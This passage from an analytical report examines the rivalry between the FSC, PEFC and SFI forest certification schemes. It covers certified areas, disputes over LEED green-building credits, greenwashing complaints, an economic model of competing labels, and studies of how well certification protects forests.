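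FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a certified area of 171.4 million hectares, up 7.4% in a year. PEFC (2025) counted 296.0 million hectares in December 2025, of which the SFI accounted for 144.9 million (116.3 million in Canada and 28.6 million in the United States). The SFI's area is almost half of PEFC's total and 85% of the FSC's worldwide total.

Adding the FSC's total to PEFC's would count some forests twice, because their owners hold both certificates. Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area* estimates that about 1.5% of the world's forests were certified under both schemes in 2024. Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026) puts the world's forests at 4.06 billion hectares, so the overlap is about 61 million hectares. Subtracting this 2024 estimate from the combined 2025 total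 gives the approximate area certified under at least one scheme.

| | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| FSC | 171.4 |
| PEFC, including the SFI | 296.0 |
| The SFI alone | 144.9 |
| FSC and PEFC added together | 467.4 |
| Estimated overlap between FSC and PEFC | about 61 |
| Total without double counting | about 406 |

FSC and PEFC together cover about a tenth of the world's forests. Roughly 110 million hectares are certified only under FSC, and 235 million only under PEFC or a scheme it endorses. It is less certain how much SFI land also has an FSC certificate, but Fernholz and colleagues estimate that 23% of certified forest in the United States had both in 2017.

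The area certified by both FSC and PEFC used to be larger, at 71 million hectares in 2017 and about 95 million in mid-2020, according to BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC*. The FSC's total also fell, from 226 million hectares in mid-2021 to 163 million in October 2024. The loss of Russian forest probably explains most of both declines. Russia had 56 million hectares of FSC forest and 31 million of PEFC forest in 2020, and both schemes shut out Russian timber after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. PEFC's list for December 2025 has no entry for Russia.

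In North America, the SFI covered three times as much land as the FSC in 2004, one and a half times as much in 2010 and more than twice as much in 2020. Fernholz and colleagues attribute the SFI's later growth to its work with Indigenous communities and a programme to bring in more forests, particularly those owned by American states. They attribute the FSC's losses in Canada largely to disputes over northern forests and caribou habitat, and also to a revised national standard. At the time of their report, Fernholz, the lead author, chaired the trustees of the American Tree Farm System's parent organisation and so had ties to the PEFC side.

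These areas are a poor measure of how many people prefer each scheme, because provincial governments control most Canadian forests and a few decisions by large forest managers can add or remove millions of hectares. PEFC and its members certify more forest, but the FSC leads among the factories and traders that handle certified wood, with 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates to PEFC's 13,977. One certificate can cover several companies, and PEFC's count may leave out firms that use the SFI's own tracking standard, but the FSC's lead is too large for either to matter much.

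### Twenty years of FSC adoption

Depoorter and Marx investigated why the FSC's growth slowed as governments were making more use of it. They tracked its certified area in every country from 2000 to 2019, using the FSC's reports, a spreadsheet it supplied and archived copies of its web pages. They added PEFC's area from 2005 and national forest areas from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The FSC's total rose from 21 million to 200 million hectares, but nearly all of that growth came before 2013. Growth averaged 18% a year up to 2013 and 1.7% afterwards.

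The world total combined three national trends. In some countries, the FSC-certified area had stopped growing, often because there was little forest left to certify. Twelve countries, including Sweden, Poland and Croatia, already had between 45% and 100% of their forests in the scheme. The certified area was still rising in other countries, such as Ukraine and Indonesia. It fell in 11 countries, including China, Bolivia and South Korea.

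Government decisions explain several of the changes. From 2012, Vietnam offered forest managers about $4.30 a hectare towards certification, and its FSC-certified area grew from about 15,000 hectares in 2011 to more than 200,000 in 2019. Bolivia passed a forestry law in 1996 with requirements close to the FSC's, and by 2007 it had 1.8 million hectares of FSC-certified forest. A new government then replaced the independent forestry regulator with an agency that lacked the capacity to enforce the rules. The certified area shrank to barely 1% of the country's forests, though the 2008 financial crisis also contributed by reducing Western demand for certified wood.

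South Korea is the clearest case of a rival displacing the FSC. Six of the eight forest managers with FSC certificates left in 2018 and 2019, and the FSC-certified area fell from almost 400,000 hectares to about 36,000. PEFC entered the country in 2019 and certified 450,000 hectares. Most of the managers who left the FSC were public agencies that moved to PEFC. Depoorter and Marx suggest that PEFC may have lobbied the government for the change, but their only evidence is the timing. They also think Chinese state forests may have switched to PEFC after it entered China in 2015, which they infer from the size of the forests that left the FSC.

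The FSC sometimes expanded despite competition from PEFC. PEFC covered nearly all of Finland's forests in the early 2000s, but the FSC still expanded to about 7% of them, mostly on land that kept its PEFC certificate. In Chile the FSC overtook PEFC, again with a large overlap. A forest manager who sells to customers with different preferences may find it worthwhile to pay for both certificates.

The study also supports the owners' argument that the FSC was a bad match for small family holdings. Small private owners hold three-quarters of the forests in France and Austria. PEFC covered 30% of French forests and the FSC 0.2%, while in Austria the figures were 83% and 0.01%. The FSC did better in countries with more public forest. The study does not show whether the problem was the cost of certification, the strictness of the rules or dislike of the people who wrote them.

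Depoorter and Marx call their explanations hypotheses, because they looked closely at only a selection of countries and several things usually changed at once. They considered whether stricter rules had driven owners away, but found no fall in the FSC's certified area in the United States between 2008 and 2016, when other researchers had found its standard there becoming stricter. Later evidence supports their emphasis on governments. In 2024 the FSC's share of German forest fell by almost four percentage points. The *Indicator* from Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, attributes this mainly to the state of Hesse, which withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of its own forest.

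## The fight over which forest label counts

A forest owner gains little from a certificate that buyers will not accept, so the FSC, the SFI and their supporters fought for the approval of outside bodies. Their longest dispute was over green buildings in the United States. They also took complaints to consumer-protection agencies. The British government tested the schemes.

### One point for certified wood

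The U.S. Green Building Council (USGBC), a membership organisation, runs a rating system called LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design). Buildings earn a LEED certificate by collecting enough points for features such as saving energy or using carefully chosen materials. One point was for using wood certified by the FSC or an approved equivalent. USGBC had still not approved any equivalent in 2016, according to Green Building Law Update's *What the LEED Pilot for Wood Is and What It Is Not* (2016), so in practice only FSC wood counted.

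This LEED point had little direct effect on the timber market. Only 1,677 new buildings had earned it under the 2009 version, and most projects never tried. But timber companies had lobbied against the FSC-only rule ever since LEED began. Both sides probably valued USGBC's approval more as an endorsement than for the sales it brought.

USGBC considered a compromise in 2006. In BuildingGreen's *FSC, LEED, and the Price of Perfectionism*, Malin, who chaired LEED's materials advisory group for eight years, says it would have given two points for FSC wood and one for wood from documented legal sources. An FSC supporter who commented on the article remembered that legal wood would have earned its point under a separate credit, and objected that LEED would be rewarding companies for obeying the law. FSC supporters organised against the proposal, and it went no further.

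In 2008 USGBC proposed to benchmark forestry schemes and recognise any that met USGBC's criteria. *Certified Wood Credit in LEED Gets Makeover* (Roberts, 2008) presents the proposal as an answer to complaints that LEED arbitrarily favoured the FSC. Forest certification experts at Yale University helped develop the criteria. By March 2010 the FSC was likely to get full credit, while the SFI and the Canadian Standards Association's scheme were likely to get half credit, according to *Revised LEED Wood Credit Slammed from Both Sides* (Malin, 2010).

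USGBC members voted on the proposal that December. Of the 965 people who had signed up to vote, 54% took part, with 55% of them in favour, 42% against and 3% abstaining (Roberts, 2010, *Not Enough Votes for LEED-Certified Wood Benchmark*). LEED's rules required a two-thirds majority, so the proposal failed and the FSC kept its monopoly.

Both the FSC's American branch and the SFI had urged members to vote no. The FSC's slogan was "FSC or better", while the SFI objected that the benchmark was too complex and that USGBC had not listened to the people affected. Each also had a commercial reason to oppose it, since the FSC would have lost its monopoly and the SFI would have been officially ranked second best. The reader who disputed Malin's account of 2006 explained the FSC side's opposition differently, saying that the FSC and its allies were close to supporting the benchmark until USGBC weakened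 some important criteria in the last round of comments.

### Two governors against LEED

The SFI's supporters then turned to politicians. Maine required new and expanded state buildings to meet LEED standards until December 2011, when Governor Paul LePage ordered the state to use only green-building standards that treated the main forestry schemes equally. LEED did not, so the order effectively barred it from state projects. LEEDuser's *Are FSC and LEED Killing American Jobs?* reports that the SFI's president, Kathy Abusow, confirmed that the SFI had lobbied in Maine.

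Georgia followed in August 2012, when Governor Nathan Deal issued an order requiring equal credit for the SFI, the American Tree Farm System and the FSC. His office's *Deal order expands state's ability to use Georgia forest products* (2012) called LEED's treatment of wood unfair. The order applied to state-funded colleges but not to school districts, according to BuildingGreen's *Georgia Outlaws LEED in Latest Battle over FSC*.

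The governors and the SFI said that LEED's rule eliminated American jobs. Abusow argued that 90% of FSC forests were outside the United States, while every SFI forest was in North America. Those shares don't show that American builders were importing wood to earn a LEED point. Corey Brinkema, president of the FSC's American branch, replied that shipping ordinary construction lumber from overseas would cost too much, and that Maine alone had 1.9 million hectares of certified land. LEED also gave credit for local materials, certified or not, and no builder had to use wood.

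The SFI's argument about access was stronger. In *Maine executive order puts forest certification on equal footing*, the SFI complained that LEED failed to recognise nearly three-quarters of North America's certified forests. If a Maine owner had only an SFI certificate, their wood did not count toward LEED's certified-wood point, however well they managed the forest.

The orders showed that USGBC also depended on others to recognise its standard. LEED is voluntary, so a state that had required it could stop doing so. Builders could also use Green Globes, a competing rating system without an FSC-only policy. One member who had voted for the 2010 benchmark told Roberts that his company would leave USGBC over the result and that he would encourage using Green Globes on his projects.

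### A way in without a vote

In April 2016 USGBC let SFI-certified wood count toward LEED through a pilot credit, a temporary provision that does not need a member vote. The credit gave projects another way to earn the certified-wood point, based on a technical standard for showing that wood came from legal sources. All the wood had to be legal, and builders could show this with certificates from the FSC, the SFI or PEFC. Green Building Law Update pointed out that USGBC had still not declared any scheme equivalent to the FSC, although timber trade groups were celebrating a victory.

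USGBC said it wanted to keep illegal wood out of buildings, according to FMLink's *USGBC* (2016). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, did not think the new route suited that purpose. Its *Trojan Horse for Big Timber* says the timber industry and the SFI had written the technical standard for their own benefit. Malin thought USGBC had decided that fighting the industry in one state after another would hurt it more than alienating the FSC's supporters.

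Malin had supported the FSC but now regretted the uncompromising attempt to exclude its rivals. Under a two-tier rule, the FSC would have had to keep improving to justify its higher score, and the SFI would have had a reason to catch up. The 2016 route rewarded both equally, so neither had that incentive. The reader who had disputed Malin's history doubted that the 2006 plan would have improved anything either, because it would have accepted both schemes as they stood. The reader thought only a benchmark could bring improvement. Neither Malin nor the reader had evidence of how the schemes would have behaved.

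### How LEED v5 scores wood

USGBC released LEED v5 in April 2025. A draft from the previous autumn had dropped the FSC's advantage. In a forum post, *Urgent* (2024), Malin asked colleagues to object before the comment period closed the next day. An architect replied that many types of mass timber (large engineered beams and panels) were almost impossible to get with reliable FSC certification, so builders needed other options.

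In January 2026 USGBC announced that it would recognise the FSC, the SFI and PEFC, though it did not score them equally. It had concluded that the tracking standards of all three offered "solid protection against deforestation", according to *U.S. Green Building Council Aligns LEED v5 to Sustainable Wood Certification Standards* (2026).

LEED v5 gives each product a score of up to 5. For each category of products, such as flooring, the builder multiplies each product's cost by its score and adds up the results. The category earns a point if this total is higher than the category's actual cost. The scores below come from FSC US's *Opportunities to Earn Points in LEED v5 Using FSC-certified Wood* (2026) and a matching guide by SFI (2026). The last column is calculated from the scores and assumes that the other products in the category score nothing.

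| Label | Score | Approximate share of spending needed for a point |
|---|---|---|
| FSC 100% | 5 | 20% |
| FSC Mix | 4 | 25% |
| SFI or PEFC chain of custody | 3 | 33% |
| FSC Recycled | 2 | 50% |

The FSC's advantage helps a builder who uses a little certified wood among many other materials. It makes no difference for a floor made entirely of certified wood, because FSC and SFI boards both earn the category's single point. Interior-design projects can earn a second point, but an all-SFI floor would earn that too. For beams and other structural wood, a separate pilot credit counts any product that scores at least 3, so all three schemes qualify on the same terms.

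USGBC keeps the scores in a separate document that it can update between versions of LEED. SFI has already asked for recognition of its own 100% label and is arguing for more points. A rule that only a two-thirds vote could change once protected the FSC's advantage, which now depends on continuing negotiations with USGBC. Builders can still register projects under the old rules in version 4 until the end of June 2027.

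### Complaints that the SFI misleads buyers

Campaigners also tried to stop the SFI from calling its forests sustainable. In September 2009 ForestEthics, an American environmental group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the SFI's marketing as "unfair and deceptive". It also asked the tax authorities to revoke the SFI's tax-exempt status, according to Dead Tree Edition's *Great Forest Certification War* (2009). A ForestEthics representative argued in The Tyee (2010) that both schemes promoted better forestry but only the FSC required it. The group also objected that large logging companies paid for and ran the SFI. The SFI called the complaints an affront to everyone working to protect forests.

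In 2010 ForestEthics also put pressure on the SFI's customers by writing to Fortune 500 companies that sent a lot of advertising by post, including insurers, financial firms and telephone companies. The letters warned of the controversy over the SFI and offered to help the companies find better ways to improve their environmental record, as the blog The Paper Planet described in *Sustainable Forestry Initiative the Target of a Troubling New Report* (2010). Campaigners had put similar pressure on Home Depot a decade earlier, but this time they were trying to discredit a rival label as well as win customers for certified wood.

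The FSC soon faced its own complaint, in a letter to the FTC from a law firm representing the Coalition for Fair Forest Certification. The coalition accused the FSC of deceptive practices and USGBC of anticompetitive behaviour for rewarding only FSC wood. The firm refused to name the coalition's members. BuildingGreen (2009) reported that many were believed to belong to the SFI, but could not confirm who they were.

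ForestEthics (2013) filed a second complaint after the FTC updated its guidance on environmental advertising. The complaint challenged the SFI's description of itself as an independent public charity. By the SFI's own account (SFI, 2022), the FTC found no violation and took no enforcement action. A decision not to act is not an endorsement, since an agency may have other reasons for leaving a case alone.

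The 2022 complaint in Canada focused on the SFI's rules. The legal charity Ecojustice, acting for the Wilderness Committee, Greenpeace Canada and other groups, asked the country's Competition Bureau to make the SFI stop calling its standard sustainable, publish a correction and pay C$10 million. The groups said the standard required companies to have programmes but not to achieve particular results in the forest. In Corporate Knights' *Canada's biggest sustainable forest label has a clear-cutting problem*, Peter Wood, a forestry academic who signed the complaint, gives endangered species as an example. A company must have a programme that "addresses" their protection, but in Wood's reading the standard includes no test of whether the programme works.

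The SFI denied this. Its spokesman told Global News that the standard used "objective performance measures and indicators". In its reply to the Bureau, the SFI said its standards were internationally recognised methodologies and argued that disagreement among experts did not make a method misleading. It also cited its public reviews and its board, on which industry has a third of the seats.

The two sides also disagreed about whether any company fails to meet the SFI standard. The complainants said they had never seen an auditor refuse or withdraw an SFI certificate. The SFI said it knew of 19 certificates that companies had given up between January 2022 and June 2024 because they could not meet new requirements. This is evidence that the standard excludes some companies, although giving up a certificate is different from having an auditor withdraw it.

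The Bureau opened an investigation but had announced no result by April 2026. It told Corporate Knights that the law required it to work confidentially, and the SFI said the Bureau had taken no enforcement action. Ecojustice had heard from the Bureau only once, at a meeting soon after the investigation began.

Canadian law has since changed to let private groups take some complaints about environmental claims directly to the Competition Tribunal. But the Tribunal will not hear them while a formal Bureau investigation is under way, according to KPMG's *Bill C-59 anti-greenwashing guidance* (2025), so the environmental groups may have to wait for the investigation they asked for. In March 2026 Parliament also removed a requirement that companies support environmental claims about their business with an "internationally recognized methodology". Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*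 says such claims now need "adequate and proper substantiation". The change could make the SFI's appeal to international recognition less useful, although its effect on a complaint from 2022 is unclear.

A complaint in Britain produced a quicker result. In 2026 Friends of the Earth objected, in a case concerning Malaysian timber, to claims by the British branch of PEFC, which endorses the SFI. PEFC UK's website had said that certification "proves" that products come from sustainably managed forests and other approved sources, and that they are good for the environment, people and the economy. After the Advertising Standards Authority raised the complaint, PEFC UK replaced this with a statement that auditors had assessed forests or suppliers against PEFC's standards. *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (Speare-Cole, 2026) reports that the regulator made no formal ruling and that PEFC UK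 said it did not accept the allegations. The new claim is much easier to defend because it describes the audit rather than the condition of the forest.

### Britain's test for government timber

The British government had faced the same choice as USGBC when it decided to buy sustainable timber. In 2004 it hired two consultancies to write criteria for judging certification schemes. Several departments, a timber trade body, WWF and the five schemes to be assessed commented on the drafts, according to TTJ's *Expert advice*. The government published the criteria that September. Defra, the environment department, explained that the assessors worked from publicly available documents.

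A scheme needed at least one mark on every relevant criterion and 75% of the available marks overall to count as evidence of sustainable forestry. In the first results, all five schemes qualified as proof of legal logging, but only the FSC and the Canadian Standards Association's scheme qualified as proof of sustainability. PEFC, the SFI and a Malaysian scheme did not meet the sustainability standard. edie reported that departments would wait six months before distinguishing between the schemes, which gave the failed schemes time to respond.

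The SFI had failed because of the rules for its label. TTJ reported that SFI forests met the sustainability requirement, but products with the SFI label did not have to contain the required 70% certified material. The SFI could therefore fix the problem by changing its label rules, without changing its forestry rules.

Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that also audits forests, reported in January 2009 that PEFC had passed a reassessment. The pass does not by itself show better forestry, because the test was based on public documents, and a scheme can gain marks on such a test by making its rules stricter or by writing down and publishing what it already does. PEFC's pass also helped the SFI, because properly tracked SFI wood can carry the PEFC label.

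Preferred by Nature noted that the government's criteria did not cover social and cultural matters beyond legal compliance, so the FSC's rules on workers and local communities earned it little credit. The government revised the criteria in 2014 to match European timber law, and the FSC passed again.

Britain's method was similar to the benchmark that USGBC's members rejected in 2010. Both set common criteria and invited comments from the schemes. But in Britain a customer made the final decision, and it could accept the result without a vote by the schemes' supporters.

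### Does rivalry end in one authority?

Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, suggest that private schemes might gain lasting authority in three phases. A scheme first recruits willing companies, then tries to win over the rest, which is harder and gives rival schemes a chance to compete. In the third phase, companies and campaigners come to accept the scheme as the proper place to settle their differences. They may still argue about the rules, but they do so within the scheme and accept decisions that go against them.

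Forest certification looks stuck in the second phase. The 2010 LEED vote was a small trial of the third, because both sides campaigned through the same procedure under rules set in advance. But each side has treated an outside body as legitimate mostly when it expected to win there. After the vote, the losing side went to governors who could override the result. When USGBC changed course in 2016, the FSC's supporters attacked the new route, and the complaint in Canada disputes whether the SFI may call its standard sustainable.

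Some authority has moved to the bodies that compare the schemes. By 2009 the British government accepted both international schemes, and USGBC now ranks several labels on one scale. This may be more stable than a victory for either side, because a forest owner can choose a scheme and still sell to most buyers. But companies and campaigners can still support the label they prefer and attack the other, so they are not what Bernstein and Cashore meant by a community that accepts shared rules.

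Bernstein and Cashore wrote only that schemes might pass through the phases, and they set no deadline, so three decades of rivalry cannot refute their theory. That is partly why it still fits these cases. The latest truce over LEED looks temporary. The president of FSC US said after the January 2026 decision that the organisation was "excited to see what comes next", while the SFI was already asking for a higher score.

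## Whether rivalry raised or lowered forest standards

Malin thought the right scoring rule in LEED would have pushed both the FSC and the SFI to improve. But a rival label can do harm by drawing companies away from a stricter one. Both effects can occur in the same market, so whether standards rise or fall overall depends on which effect is larger.

### Newcomers and switchers

In a hypothetical example, a strict label requires 10 units of environmental improvement from each forest owner, and 40 owners adopt it, for a total of 400 units. An industry association then launches a lenient label that requires only 4 units. Thirty owners who had no label before adopt it, adding 120 units (30 × 4). But some owners also switch from the strict label to the lenient one, and each switch reduces the total by 6 units (10 − 4).

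If 25 owners switch, the loss is 150 units and the total falls to 370. If only 10 switch, the loss is 60 and the total rises to 460. The break-even point is 20 switchers, when the gain and the loss are both 120. The lenient label therefore does good overall when:

newcomers × 4 > switchers × (10 − 4)

The body that runs the strict label may also change its rules in response. Suppose 25 forest owners have left and it raises its requirement from 10 units to 12. If the other 15 stay, they add 30 units and bring the total back to 400. If it lowers the requirement instead, it may keep more forest owners but will get less from each.

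Forestry has had both newcomers and switchers. The South Korean public agencies that left the FSC for PEFC were switchers. Most of the French family owners in PEFC were probably newcomers, since the FSC had never attracted many of them. Nobody knows how many of each there are worldwide, because nobody knows which PEFC owners would have joined the FSC if it had been the only label.

The example also assumes that the lenient rules require newcomers to change their practices. If the rules only describe what newcomers already do, certifying them adds nothing, and every switch from the stricter scheme is a loss.

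### A model of two competing labels

The example takes the industry association's standard as given. In *Competing Environmental Labels*, the economists Fischer and Lyon (2014) modeled an environmental group and an industry association that each choose how strict to be.

The model has many firms, each with its own cost per unit of environmental improvement. Consumers will pay more for greener products, though each extra unit of improvement raises the price by less than the one before. They can't see how a firm behaves, so without a label no firm has a reason to improve. A firm with unit cost θ adopts a standard s if the higher price more than covers the cost of qualifying, or p(s) − θs > p(0), where p(s) is the price of a product made to that standard and p(0) is the price of an unlabelled one.

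The environmental group chooses the standard that produces the most total improvement. A stricter standard gets more improvement from each firm that joins but persuades fewer firms to join. The industry association chooses the standard that maximizes the firms' combined profits. Both labels are accurate, and consumers know exactly what each one means.

Under most common assumptions about how costs vary between firms, an environmental group running the only label would set a stricter standard than an industry association would in the same position. When both run labels and the association's is the weaker one, the association sets a weaker standard than it would if it had the only label. The firms with the lowest costs, which would profit most from a demanding standard, have moved to the environmental group's label, so the association has to suit firms with higher costs, which prefer an easier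 standard.

The environmental group could respond by loosening its own standard to win firms back or by tightening it to get more from those that remain.

Fischer and Lyon work through a case in which costs vary evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 per unit. The last column below is calculated from their figures by multiplying each standard by the number of firms that adopt it.

| Labels available | Environmental group's standard (share of firms) | Industry's standard (share of firms) | Total improvement per 100 firms |
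|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's only | 9.00 (15.6%) | none | 140 |
| Industry's only | none | 2.16 (43.2%) | 94 |
| Both | 9.00 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 140 |

Adding the industry label raises the share of firms with a label from about 16% to 51%, but total improvement does not change. The gains from firms that newly adopt a label exactly offset the losses from firms that switch to the industry label. Fischer and Lyon prove that this always happens when costs are spread evenly across firms.

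With other patterns of cost and price, total improvement can rise or fall. In one simulation, consumers paid well for even modest improvements. The environmental group's share of firms fell from 80% to 20%, even though it loosened its standard. Every firm ended up with a label, but total improvement dropped sharply. In another simulation, the group's share fell from 16% to 5%, but it tightened its standard and total improvement rose.

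A second label tends to help when firms' costs differ widely, because the two labels serve different firms. It can also help when only a few firms can improve cheaply, since a strict label alone would leave out most of the industry. It tends to do harm when costs are similar and both labels compete for the same firms. Fischer and Lyon suggest that rivalry may therefore be useful early on, and that an industry may do better with fewer labels once most firms have learned to improve cheaply.

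In this model, industry profits are higher with both labels than with the industry's alone, so a trade association has no reason to want the stricter label gone. This does not fit well with the bitter fight between the two sides over LEED. One likely reason for the mismatch is that each label's price in the model depends only on its own standard, whereas real labels can take customers from each other.

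The model also leaves out campaigning, which Fischer and Lyon name as a possible extension. Environmental groups publicly attacked the SFI and pressured retailers that accepted it. This gave the SFI a reason, absent from the model, to tighten its rules.

### Forty-eight issues in two rulebooks

Researchers have disagreed about how rivalry affected the written rules. *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (Overdevest, 2010) presented forestry as a case of "ratcheting" standards, which rise in steps and do not slip back. Other researchers variously thought that rival schemes were racing to the bottom, converging or moving apart.

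Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, thought that this disagreement came partly from bias and partly from researchers measuring different things. They separated three measures of stringency: scope, prescriptiveness and the level of performance required. They then compared the FSC's American standard with the SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from a U.S. Green Building Council report, and tracked both standards from 2008 to 2016.

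The two schemes covered much the same issues throughout, and their scope hardly changed, although both added carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC became more so, which widened the gap between them. Judge-Lord and colleagues call this pattern "upwardly divergent".

The difference between the measures helps to explain how the Congressional Research Service could find the schemes very similar while campaigners called the SFI weak. The SFI's standard often had language like the FSC's on the same subject but without a mandatory threshold. Some of the differences during the study period were:

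| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present; maintain their habitat and viable populations | Have a programme to protect threatened species at known sites; protect viable populations of imperilled species |
| Old-growth forest | Normally map it as conservation forest; restore a portion where it would naturally occur | Support and take part in conservation programmes |
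| Conversion to non-forest | Prohibited, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Indigenous peoples | Obtain free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | Have a written policy of recognising and respecting their rights |
| Right to organise | Let workers associate freely; develop a way to resolve disputes | Obey the law; train staff on workers' rights |

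Judge-Lord and colleagues could compare most performance levels only in words, as in this table, so they did not add them up into a score. However, both schemes set a numerical limit on the average size of clearcuts, areas where loggers fell nearly all the trees at once. BuildingGreen, in an article that favours the FSC, gives this limit as about 16 hectares under the FSC and 48.5 under the SFI, which is about three times as large.

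*Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S.* has the same figures but gives the FSC's as a limit for plantations. It adds that the SFI sets no binding maximum for a single clearcut unless state rules impose one, so a company could make one very large clearcut if its others were small enough to bring down the average. Still, a numerical limit on the average partly supports the SFI's claim that it uses objective performance measures.

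Judge-Lord and colleagues also found that the FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may have benefited them. On some issues, the SFI was the more prescriptive scheme. One explanation in the study is that an industry can use its scheme to make every member contribute to things that help them all, such as the industry's reputation. Training loggers could be an example, because any mill that later buys their wood benefits from their skills.

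In an earlier version of the research, *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?* (2015), the same three researchers contrasted their results with a prediction Cashore had made with Auld and Newsom in 2004, that the two schemes would become more alike but never identical. The researchers found instead that both schemes were adding requirements, and wondered whether weak demand for certified wood would eventually stop them.

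The widening gap may partly reflect how the FSC organised its rules. *Differences between the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI)* (Howe, 2011) reports that the FSC had until recently used nine regional standards in the United States. Judge-Lord and colleagues say the new national standard contained many more requirements than the earlier national template. If some of those requirements were already in the regional standards, the change for forest owners was smaller than this comparison suggests.

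Much of the FSC's increase also seems to have come from that one rewrite, whereas the SFI revised its rules in smaller steps. The SFI has compared its own 2022 standard with an FSC standard for the United States that dates from 2010. The FSC has since produced a new 250-page American standard, dated 2026, so the 2016 results are not a reliable description of the schemes today.

None of this proves that rivalry made the rules stricter. Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one scheme had copied the other on carbon or both had responded to something else. In *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification*, Kadam (2022) compared the two schemes with three international protocols on sustainable forestry and found that both had moved closer to them. Kadam thinks the FSC may have been instrumental in changing the other systems' ecological criteria.

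Kadam also found that the SFI's standard changed as the SFI went from an industry programme to an independent organisation. AF&PA had given up control to make the scheme more credible, so competition for buyers' trust may have indirectly strengthened the SFI's rules.

### Did the rules change the forests?

A study of written rules cannot show what forest owners did. Because owners choose whether to apply for certification, good studies of their practices try to compare each certified forest with an uncertified one that was similar beforehand.

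There are few such studies. Doswald, Murat and Prowse (2025) reviewed the evidence from developing countries in *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*, written for the Green Climate Fund's Independent Evaluation Unit. They had enough good studies of land-tenure reform to combine the results statistically, but called for more rigorous research on certification.

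Another systematic review, *Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification*, reports positive effects on deforestation in 54% of cases and neutral effects in 46%. For forest degradation, which means damage to forests that remain standing, the results were 70% positive, 21% neutral and 9% mixed. The review found no clear evidence that one scheme worked better than another, but there was little research on PEFC. These percentages don't measure how large the effects were.

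The effects researchers have found are often small. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies that matched certified land with similar uncertified land. In Indonesia, villages with FSC-certified logging lost less forest than comparable villages. In Peru, one study found a 0.1% reduction in forest loss in one of three regions, and in Cameroon another found a 0.03% reduction in one of four. Researchers found no effect on deforestation in Mexico. In Sweden, neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced forest degradation.

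Dröge and colleagues then compared whole countries. They combined satellite records of tree loss with the share of each country's forest certified by the FSC and PEFC from 2005 to 2019, and adjusted for other influences, including income, population growth, corruption and the size of the farming sector. Countries with a larger share of certified forest did not lose less forest. In two of the three analyses, certification was associated with slightly more loss, but by less than 0.01% for a 10% increase in coverage. The researchers had expected the FSC to do better than PEFC because they considered it stricter, but found no difference.

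This result is weak evidence against certification. The schemes certify forests that people log, and a satellite records felled trees as a loss even if the owner replants. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, where deforestation rates tend to be lower anyway. National totals can also hide local improvements. The researchers needed precise maps of certified forests to look for these improvements, but neither scheme provided them.

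Forest area is also a crude measure of good forestry, since an owner can spare rare trees or protect wildlife without changing the forest's area. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias et al., 2024) reviewed 57 studies and found a greater variety of plants in FSC-certified areas, while the results for mammals depended on the species' ecological traits. Dröge and colleagues also cite research in Gabon and the Republic of Congo that found more large mammals in FSC-certified forests, with particular benefits for critically endangered species such as forest elephants and western lowland gorillas.

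There is much less research on the industry-backed schemes. Kadam studied mills in the US state of Georgia that held the SFI's fibre-sourcing certificate, which covers how a mill buys wood from other people's land. With some qualifications, the certificate was associated with loggers in the mills' supply areas following recommended forestry practices more closely. This gives some support to the SFI's old argument that it could improve forestry on land its members did not own.

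### Three programmes in Chile

Chile offers a more direct comparison of rival schemes. By the end of the twentieth century, deforestation there was mainly caused by companies replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Three private programmes tried to stop this. Some timber companies joined the FSC. The main forestry trade association and several semi-public agencies developed a national scheme called CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. In 2003, the two largest companies, Arauco and CMPC, agreed with Home Depot and ten environmental groups not to clear natural forest on their land.

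All three programmes banned the conversion of natural forest to plantations, so Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, could judge them by the same measure. They used land-use maps to calculate the rate of natural forest conversion on each property in 1986–2001 and in 2001–2011. They then compared the change in that rate on participating properties with the change on similar properties outside the programmes. For example, if the rate fell from 3% a year to 2% on a certified property and from 3% to 2.5% on similar uncertified land, this method would credit certification with only the extra half a percentage point.

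The FSC had the largest effect, reducing the annual conversion rate by 0.87 percentage points (±0.37) on properties that had only an FSC certificate. The 2003 agreement on its own reduced the rate by 0.51 points (±0.30). CERTFOR on its own had no statistically significant effect. Properties in several programmes did no better than those in one, and in some comparisons did worse.

Together, the programmes cut the rate of conversion by between 2% and 23%, although this result was not statistically significant in one of the alternative analyses. They saved about 3,800 hectares of natural forest, while companies on the properties studied had converted 124,000 hectares between 1986 and 2011. All three programmes had promised to end conversion, so even a 23% reduction falls far short. But the second period began before the programmes did, which makes compliance look worse than it was.

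Rivalry seems to have improved CERTFOR's written rules. Early outside assessments found that it protected natural forests weakly, but its final plantation standard clearly limited the conversion of natural forests to plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin think that competition from the FSC may have caused the change. Rivalry also did not permanently keep companies out of the stricter FSC. Arauco and CMPC had backed CERTFOR as an alternative, but environmental groups kept criticising it, and both companies eventually sought FSC certificates as well.

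The companies that chose the FSC had already been converting forest more slowly than the others, and the early adopters had to be willing to work with environmental groups. Comparing changes over time accounts for constant differences between companies, such as their usual way of working. It cannot rule out that some companies had already decided to stop clearing forest and chose the FSC for that reason. Heilmayr and Lambin also do not claim that cooperation with environmental groups caused the better results, because they had only three programmes to compare.

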